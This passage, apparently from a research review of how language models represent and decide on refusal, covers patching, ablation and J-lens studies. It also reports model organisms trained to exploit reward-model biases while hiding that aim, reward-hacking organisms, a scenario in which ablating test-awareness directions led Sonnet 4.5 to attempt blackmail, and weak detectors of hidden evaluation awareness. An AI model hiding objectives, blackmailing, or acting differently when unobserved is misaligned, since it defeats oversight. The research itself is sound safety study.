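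The experiment also shows that a direction can predict refusal well without being effective at causing it. One direction cleanly separates refused from answered replies in the activations, but adding it caused a refusal in at most one of five trials. The harm direction separates those replies less well but is much more effective at changing them.

### Different refusals at different layers

All of these experiments concern harmful requests. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* compares harmful requests with questions about the model itself, such as "What is your system prompt?", which Gemma-2-9B-IT also declines. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into thousands of learned features, and removes the 250 features most associated with one kind of prompt. A language model then rates each reply's compliance from 0 to 5. The table gives the change in that rating at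 the three layers tested, out of 42.

| Layer | Harm features removed, harmful requests | Harm features removed, questions about itself | Self-reference features removed, questions about itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | +0.05 | Not reported | +0.35 |
| 20 | +0.85 | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| 31 | +0.75 | +0.65 | +0.20 |

Removing harm features has no measurable effect at layer 9 and a clear effect at layer 20. At layer 31 it also affects responses to questions about the model itself, perhaps because late layers contain wording common to both kinds of refusal. The paper argues that these differences across layers point to separate mechanisms.

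That is plausible for the harm features, but the self-reference column could be mostly noise. Each category has only 10 to 20 test prompts, and the interval for the +0.20 at layer 20 runs from −0.15 to +0.55. The near-zero result at layer 9 is also ambiguous. The model may not have formed a relevant signal by then, or the 32 later layers may have recomputed it from what the ablation left.

### From attention to the MLPs

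Testing a path through the model takes two interventions, one to start an effect and another to block it on the way. Weng and colleagues use 100 matched pairs of harmful and benign prompts. At the position that predicts the first word of the answer, they replace the attention outputs in a band of layers with those from the other prompt in the pair, which shifts the refusal score. They then repeat the patch while holding a set of later MLPs at their original outputs. If the effect travels through those MLPs, the shift should be smaller.

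The table shows how much of it disappeared when Weng and colleagues patched from the harmful prompt into the benign one. For comparison, they also held fixed the same number of randomly chosen later MLPs.

| Model | Effect blocked by the selected MLPs | By random later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 49% |
| Qwen3-8B | 65% | 30% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 82% | 74% |

The attention patch also changed replies. Gemma-4-12B refused 14 of the 100 benign requests at baseline, 58 after the patch, and 16 after the patch with the selected MLPs held fixed. This is good evidence that later MLPs in these models turn information brought in by attention into a refusal. But in Qwen3.5-9B, holding the selected MLPs fixed blocked only 19 per cent of the effect, so the pathway is weaker in some models than in others.

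In Gemma, four MLPs drawn at random did nearly as well as the four selected ones, and in the reverse direction the gap was only two percentage points. This is much stronger evidence that the MLPs after the attention band matter as a group than that any particular layers in that range do.

### Redundancy and the idea of one location

Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in 13 open chat models depends on a single direction in the residual stream. Many layers can write to this direction and read from it, so it need not be tied to one layer. In Llama-3.1-8B, the most effective version of the direction comes from layer 12, yet intervening on every layer except 12 works as well as intervening on all 32, so no single layer appears to be necessary.

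That comparison is less decisive than it looks. Whatever layer 12 adds along the refusal direction stays in the residual stream, so if only layer 12 is spared, the intervention at layer 13 can remove that addition before it has much effect.

Other experiments support the same conclusion and avoid this problem. In *Refusal mechanisms*, patching only six attention heads made Llama-2 refuse harmless requests, although it refused flatly only when their outputs were doubled. The model still refused harmful requests as strongly as before when the same heads were ablated or given their outputs from harmless requests. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) patched single heads at the last token of a Llama model. The most effective heads each turned only 3 of 49 mistaken refusals into answers, and none changed any of ten refusals of harmful requests. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What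 the Model Knows* found that in OLMo-3 it takes 67 heads to account for 80 per cent of what attention specifically writes along the refusal direction, with the largest contributing under 12 per cent.

To see how redundancy affects a search for the layer that matters, suppose the refusal score starts at −2 and three layers each add 3 when the request is harmful.

| Run | Refusal score | Reply |
|---|---|---|
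| Harmful request | 7 | Refusal |
| Harmful request, one of the three layers ablated | 4 | Refusal |
| Harmful request, all three ablated | −2 | Answer |
| Harmless request | −2 | Answer |
| Harmless request, one layer patched from the harmful run | 1 | Refusal |

Ablating any one of the three layers on its own has little effect on the reply, yet patching suggests that each of them is the location of refusal. Both results are correct, and they seem to conflict only if we expect refusal to be located in a single layer. It would be more useful to identify a set of layers and report whether that set is sufficient for the refusal, necessary for it, or both.

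Layers can also look interchangeable because a signal persists across them. In seven cases where a 64-layer model refuses a statement but not the corresponding question, *Question, Then Affirm* (2026) patches activations from the question into the statement.

| Positions replaced | Refusals removed, out of 7 |
|---|---|
| Punctuation mark only | 0 at every layer from 51 to 55 |
| Last prompt token only | 4 at layers 51 to 54, 5 at layer 55 |
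| A region of 22 tokens | 7 at every layer from 51 to 55 |

The results depended on the choice of positions and hardly at all on the choice of layer. The paper picks layer 52 for further study using a secondary measure, and acknowledges that other layers may work too. Reporting only "layer 52" would suggest a much more precise location than the data support.

### Side effects of an intervention

An intervention can put the model into a state that no real prompt would produce. In the run where Llama-2 treated a pie as illegal, the intervention combined the meaning of one request with the harm signal of another. Such states are informative as long as the later layers still work normally, which they sometimes don't. In Gemma-2-9B-IT, *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* added a harm direction at layer 20 and still got coherent text at every strength tested. At layers 25, 28 and 31, the text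 broke down at lower strengths, and at layer 31 one of the tested strengths made every reply degenerate. Researchers who count only whether the model stopped refusing could mistake this damage for a change of decision.

An intervention can leave the text coherent and still have a mixed effect. When *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* removed the refusal direction from OLMo-3 at layer 16 alone, refusals of harmful requests rose from 62 to 78 per cent. Of 100 requests, 33 switched from answer to refusal and 17 from refusal to answer. Removing any of five random directions switched none. The direction clearly matters at that layer, but if it simply represented an amount of refusal, removing it should have reduced refusals.

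Later layers may also partly cancel a change made at an earlier one. Weng and colleagues repeated their blocking experiment on separate prompts, this time holding later attention outputs fixed instead of MLP outputs. The effect of the original patch grew by 15 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 35 per cent in Qwen3-8B, so those attention layers had been cancelling part of the patch when their outputs were allowed to vary. A weak result at an early layer can therefore mean that the layer contributes little, or that it contributes a lot and later layers compensate for the change.

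The choice of prompt pairs also limits the conclusions. Patching detects whatever differs between two prompts, and "bomb" and "pie" differ in topic as well as in harm. Testing sixteen objects in one sentence frame can't show where the model handles a request that is dangerous because of its purpose or a detail from an earlier message. In preliminary tests for the Llama-2 experiments, other prompt templates had four refusal heads in common, which is some evidence that the heads aren't specific to one format.

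### Reasoning models and the opening of the chain of thought

In a reasoning model, the text the model writes before its answer can matter more for refusal than any layer at the end of the prompt. Yamaguchi and colleagues sampled five chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then five answers for each chain, and scored every answer from 0 for refusal to 1 for full compliance. In all four models, scores varied more between answers that followed different chains than between answers that followed the same one, which would not be expected if the end of the prompt settled the outcome. In gpt-oss-20b, answers that followed the same chain received nearly identical scores, with an average standard deviation of 0.003.

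To find the sentence at which the outcome stops varying, they then cut each chain of thought short after successive sentences and let the model continue ten times from each cut. In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the first sentence often settled the outcome. For one prompt, two openings with nearly the same meaning led to average compliance scores of 0.98 and 0.00 over 15 continuations each. The same two sentences gave 1.00 and 0.13 in a Qwen model distilled from the same teacher. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually over the chain.

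These 32 prompts per model came from a subset chosen because different chains of thought led to opposite outcomes, so they show that the opening of a chain can determine the outcome, but not how often this happens. For many other prompts, the model refused every time. This could be because the refusal was already determined before the chain began, or because every chain reached the same conclusion.

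In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, text inserted into gpt-oss-20b's chain of thought could make the model refuse benign requests or answer harmful ones. A passage arguing that a benign request was harmful produced a refusal in 7 of 7 cases. Arguments that a harmful request was benign produced an answer in 6 of 10 cases, and in 5 of 10 when repeated. As the arguments for answering grew stronger, the activation moved along the refusal direction, but it moved at least as far along about one in five random directions, so this movement doesn't show that the refusal direction caused the change.

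Interventions on activations seem to have less influence after a model has written out its reasoning. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that removing a refusal direction in reasoning models changed replies less reliably than in ordinary chat models and damaged other abilities more. Weng and colleagues' attention patch raised Gemma-4-12B's refusals of benign requests from 14 to 58 without reasoning, but only from 8 to 9 when the model reasoned first. They applied the patch at one position, directly before the answer. By then the model can draw on its whole chain of thought, which the patch leaves unchanged.

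## Readouts, probes and interventions as evidence of a disposition to refuse

A model's disposition to refuse covers what it would do, including with requests that nobody has sent yet. In the same way, a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it, because it would break if somebody did. Two models have different dispositions if both always refuse "Tell me how to make a bomb." but only one still refuses when the request is part of a short story.

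For a request $x$ in a context $c$, which includes the system prompt and any earlier messages, let $r(x, c)$ be the probability that the model refuses. A single refusal is one sample of the model's response to one request in one context. A disposition is the pattern of $r$ over a range of requests and contexts, so a claim about one is incomplete until the researcher specifies the range.

### What the J-lens averages over

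Gurnee and colleagues average the Jacobian over contexts so that the J-lens captures a disposition, namely which words an activation would promote if the occasion arose.

In one experiment, researchers told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in its activations and asked it to report any thought it detected. They then added the J-lens vector for a word such as "lightning" throughout the user's turn. In most trials, the model named the word at the point in its reply where it reported a thought. The vector didn't make it write "lightning" any earlier, so it had prepared the model to say the word under a particular condition.

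However, the J-lens reading describes a disposition of one activation, while $r$ describes the model. The J-lens keeps that activation fixed and averages the later layers' effects over ordinary text. To learn about $r$, a researcher has to change the request, and each new request produces a new activation. If "cannot" ranks high on the bomb request, we learn that this activation tends to promote "cannot", but nothing about the activation that the short-story version would produce. To study the model's disposition, a researcher therefore needs readings from many requests, together with the replies.

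### A hidden objective on ordinary prompts

In one test, the J-lens found the same words across many unrelated prompts given to a model organism, a model that researchers deliberately train to have some property so that they can study it. Samuel Marks and colleagues had trained this one to believe that reward models, which score replies during training, have certain biases, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate. They also trained it to exploit these biases and to hide that objective from users.

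Gurnee and colleagues compared the organism with a baseline model trained without the hidden objective. They used neutral prompts ("What is 17 times 23?"), prompts related to one of the biases (a request for a banana bread recipe) and questions about the model itself. At the start of each reply, they checked whether "reward" or "bias" was among the top 25 J-lens words in the workspace layers. In the organism, these words appeared consistently in all three groups, most often on the bias-related prompts. In the baseline, neither word appeared on any prompt. Neither word appeared when they applied the logit lens to the organism at the same positions.

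This is good evidence that the J-lens can detect something training instilled across contexts, and that the logit lens can miss it. But the organism also learned a set of claims about reward models and their biases, so the two words could reflect that knowledge instead of a disposition to exploit the biases. A control model that learned the same claims, but not the habit of exploiting the biases, would help distinguish these explanations.

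Results from a second organism make this a serious concern. Its training began with documents describing reward hacks, which are ways to pass a coding test without doing the task properly. Reinforcement learning then taught it to use them. On 40 ordinary coding requests, words such as "fake", "secretly" and "fraud" were already prominent in the readings after training on the documents alone, while a baseline model showed almost none. Reinforcement learning strengthened the signal, and later safety training partly weakened it. The readings therefore depend on the topics in the training data as well as on learned behaviour. A test for a disposition to refuse would need a similar control, because a model trained on documents about refusals might show "cannot" in its readings without refusing any more often.

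### "BUT" before an argument for the other option

A J-lens reading can also differ sharply from the reply that follows it. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes with no agreed right answer, such as better animal welfare and lower food costs. Where it had a clear preference, they forced its reply to begin by choosing the other option. Immediately after the forced choice, "BUT" became prominent in the J-lens readout. It was much weaker in the base model and when the forced choice matched the model's preference.

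After the forced opening, the model rarely objected. It argued for the option in that opening in 88 per cent of cases and ended its turn in 11 per cent. In the one remaining case it backtracked, but only to write that it had no preferences.

Two controls forced the model to open with a plainly wrong statement. In one, the statement was a factual error, and in the other it gave a person an implausible preference, such as a cost-of-living campaigner choosing higher food costs. The model corrected itself or ended its turn in nearly every case, and argued for the wrong statement only 3 per cent of the time. Yet "BUT" was much weaker in these controls, so anyone who used it to predict objections would have expected fewer in the controls, when there were actually more.

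Perhaps the model has a disposition to object and the forced opening masks it, as packing foam stops a fragile glass from breaking. The link between "BUT" and the model's own preferences fits this explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the word may have no effect on the reply. The obvious test would be to remove the "BUT" direction, which the paper doesn't report doing. If the arguments then became more one-sided, that would show the direction had some effect. Strengthening it might make the model backtrack, but that would only show that a stronger signal can produce an objection.

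"BUT" in the readout could also reflect a concession later in the reply, since the default J-lens includes effects on later tokens. A reply such as "Option A, but food would cost more" still argues for option A. Counting concessions in the replies would test this.

If "cannot" ranks high in the readout while the model continues an opening forced by an attacker, the model may still finish the harmful answer. The high rank would be a reason to test for a masked refusal, which would require changing the opening or the activation and comparing the replies.

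### Tasks that survive without the J-space

The J-lens can also miss information that the model uses. In an example from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Sonnet 4.5 continues a text with fixed-width lines and breaks them at about the right column, so it must keep track of their length. The J-lens shows essentially no numbers during this task. Numbers appear only when a question requires the line length, and swapping their directions then changes the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap doesn't move the line breaks.

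A word can also appear in the readout without affecting the model's output on a task. When the model reads a Spanish passage, "Spanish" appears at similar rates whether the model has to name the language or continue the text. Swapping the "Spanish" direction for "French" makes the model name French as the language and Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it, but the model still continues the passage in Spanish.

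To test more generally which abilities depend on the J-space, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active J-lens directions at every token across a band of layers. They kept the directions for the intact model's ten most likely next tokens, so that the ablation would affect reasoning more than output. They then tested Sonnet 4.5 on 14 tasks.

| Effect of the ablation | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Almost none, even over the widest band of layers | Multiple-choice knowledge questions, odd one out, finding an answer in a text, sentiment, judging grammar |
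| Score falls well below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5 | Multi-hop questions, open trivia questions, analogies, translation, summaries, a letter-substitution cipher, sonnets |
| Less damage when the model writes out its steps | Mathematics word problems (tested with and without written steps) |

Gurnee and colleagues call the computations that survive "automatic". They warn that a well-practised misaligned behaviour might bypass the J-space in the same way.

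### Is refusing a flagrant request automatic?

None of the 14 tasks involves refusal, so the following is a hypothesis. Refusing a flagrantly harmful request may be closer to judging sentiment than to answering a multi-hop question. The model has to sort the request into one of two groups and write a stock phrase that training has reinforced many times. If so, the J-lens might show no refusal words in the layers that matter for refusal, or it might show danger words that have no effect on the refusal. Mosafer's small model learned to refuse while its J-lens safety score fell to chance, which fits the hypothesis unless the lens was too noisy.

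Another experiment by Gurnee and colleagues suggests the opposite. They wrote 63 prompts that imply a concept without naming it, for example France through croissants and the Louvre. The model then had to name either the implied country or a different one. Removing the "France" direction in the early workspace layers hardly affected the model's ability to name France, but made it fail about five times as often when the task was to avoid France. Deliberately avoiding an answer therefore depended on the J-space, and refusing may too if it works in a similar way.

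A direct test could apply the same ablation to two kinds of harmful request. In some, the danger would be obvious, as in the bomb request. In others, the model would have to infer the danger, for example by identifying a poison from a chain of clues. The researcher would read the complete replies, since a change in the first word may not change whether the model refuses.

| Flagrant requests | Requests that need inference | Interpretation |
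|---|---|---|
| Still refused | Answered | Supports the hypothesis |
| Answered | Answered | Both kinds of refusal depend on the J-space |
| Still refused | Still refused | Neither kind depends on the directions removed |

The test would need several controls:

- **Harmless requests and random directions.** Removing equally large random components would show whether any change in refusals comes from general damage.
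- **A comprehension question.** If the ablated model can no longer work out which poison the clues describe, an answer doesn't show that it has lost its disposition to refuse poison requests.
- **Two versions of the ablation.** The original recipe spares likely next tokens, which at the last prompt token would include "I" or "Sorry". A second version should remove those as well. If only the second version stops refusals, it may have blocked the wording without changing the decision.

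Swapping the "dangerous" and "safe" directions, as with Spanish and French, would add to this evidence. The researcher could then ask the model either to carry out the request or to say whether it is harmful. If the swap changed the model's verdict but not its refusal, the J-space would be supplying the model's description of the request without controlling whether it refuses.

### Many detectors, one hidden state

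The context $c$ includes whether a model represents its situation as a test, which can affect its behaviour. In a fictional scenario that tempts Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the unmodified model attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. After Gurnee and colleagues removed J-lens directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional", it did so in 13. The ablation also reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test from 71 to 3 per cent, so it may have affected blackmail by changing the written reasoning. Refusal rates measured in obvious tests could likewise differ from those in ordinary use.

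Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues compared J-lens readouts with other detectors on this kind of hidden state in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026). They trained Qwen3.5-27B to put the symbol § in its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to stop mentioning evaluations in its reasoning. Each reply is labelled by whether it contains the symbol, and the detectors have to predict that label from activations recorded before the symbol appears.

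The detectors were ten linear probes, 22 J-lens readouts based on different word lists and scoring rules, and activation oracles, which are copies of a model trained to answer questions about an activation. Donnelly and colleagues built all of them on the original Qwen model, which had never learned what § means. They applied the detectors at 11 points in the input, reasoning and answer. All three methods did best just before the model began to reason. The table gives the ROC-AUC at that point (0.5 is chance).

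| Prompts | Best probe | Best J-lens readout | "Anthropic" J-lens readout | Best oracle readout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real user conversations (WildChat) | 0.794 | 0.821 | 0.676 | 0.562 |
| Reasoning problems (BBH) | 0.850 | 0.777 | 0.542 | 0.716 |
| Harmful requests with test cues (EvalAwareBench) | 0.512 | 0.657 | 0.519 | 0.702 |
| Agent tasks with test cues (Triggers) | 0.527 | 0.516 | 0.446 | 0.517 |
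| Median | 0.661 | 0.717 | 0.531 | 0.632 |

Donnelly and colleagues conclude that none of the methods is reliable. The medians also somewhat overstate how well the methods work. Every BBH prompt begins with "Answer" or "Make", and that word alone predicts the symbol with an AUC of 0.973, so a detector could score well by detecting the format. Without BBH, the medians fall to 0.53 for the probe, 0.66 for the best J-lens readout and 0.56 for the oracle. The J-lens also had 22 chances to produce a good readout, while the probes had ten, so its narrow lead doesn't show that it is the better method.

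One probe direction predicted the symbol no better than chance on WildChat (AUC 0.477). But adding this direction to the activations raised the symbol's frequency on WildChat from 14.8 to 37.5 per cent, and subtracting it lowered the frequency to 0.9 per cent. The harm direction in Sarvam-30B was also more useful for steering than for prediction.

Flaws in the label could also partly explain the low scores. The organism used the symbol on nearly all multiple-choice knowledge questions, but on only 2.6 per cent of the StrongREJECT harmful requests. It seems to respond more to exam-style questions than to signs that a user is testing its safety. But when the system prompt included an explicit statement that the interaction was an evaluation, the StrongREJECT figure rose to 93.9 per cent.

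These scores don't imply that the same detectors would do badly on refusal, because a refusal has its own vocabulary and models are not usually trained to hide it. The scores are more relevant to a refusal that doesn't appear in the reply, such as a masked one, because the researcher would again be looking for a state that the text doesn't reveal.

The gap between the two J-lens readouts in the table comes only from their word lists and scoring rules. Neither shows which layer matters, because each score is an average over layers 24 to 58 of 64.

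### Four methods, four layers

In this constructed example, a 32-layer model refuses 200 harmful requests and answers 200 harmless ones. Each harmful request has a harmless partner that differs by one word, with "pie" in place of "bomb", for example. A researcher applies the probe and both lenses at the last prompt token. For patching, the researcher runs the model on a harmful request and replaces the activations at every differing position before the last prompt token with those from the harmless partner.

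| Method and result | Layer | What it supports | What it doesn't support |
|---|---|---|---|
| A probe for refusal first exceeds 95% accuracy on new pairs | 9 | The refusal is predictable at this token | The model has settled on refusing, or the probe detects refusal and not just harm |
| Patching changes the first reply token for the last time | 14 | After this layer, this change to the request comes too late | No other change can prevent the refusal |
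| "cannot" first enters the J-lens top ten | 18 | The activation promotes "cannot" on average across ordinary text | Earlier layers contain no refusal signal, or this signal causes the refusal |
| "Sorry" first outranks "Sure" in the logit lens | 25 | The vector now favours "Sorry" when the unembedding matrix is applied directly | The refusal forms at layer 25 |

All four results can be true of the same model. Attention might carry a harm signal to the last prompt token by layer 9 and finish by layer 14. Later layers could then turn the signal into a representation that promotes "cannot", and finally into one that the unembedding matrix maps to "Sorry".

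Some other pairs of results couldn't both be true:

- **Probe and blocked attention.** Suppose the researcher blocks all attention from the differing words and everything after them to the last prompt token in layers 1 to 9, and finds that the activation there is exactly the same as before. Then nothing about the difference had reached that token, and the activations for "bomb" and "pie" must be identical. No probe could tell them apart at layer 9.
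- **Two patches that create the same state.** After layer 14, putting the pie activations into the bomb run at every differing position except the last still gives a refusal. Putting only the bomb run's last-token activation into the pie run at the same layer creates exactly the same set of activations. The refusal score for the first reply token must therefore be the same, and if it isn't, one of the experiments contains an error.
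- **The two lenses at the last layer.** If the J-lens targets the final layer, both lenses must reproduce the model's output there. Different top words at layer 32 would mean a mistake in at least one implementation.

If ablating the "cannot" direction at layer 18 leaves every refusal in place, this counts against the claim that the refusals need that direction. But it doesn't contradict the J-lens reading, which concerns average effects, and another signal may be enough to produce the refusals.

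None of the four layers establishes a disposition beyond plain requests like these. Suppose the researcher puts the 200 harmful requests into short stories, and the model now answers 120 of them. The probe still predicts refusal for 190, so it was probably detecting harm. The J-lens top ten includes "cannot" for 75 of the 80 refused stories and only 10 of the 120 answered ones. Here the J-lens would be better evidence than the probe about when the model refuses, even though the probe was almost perfect on the plain requests. The patching result would still hold for the original pairs, but the researcher would have to repeat the patching on the stories to learn when those refusals are settled.
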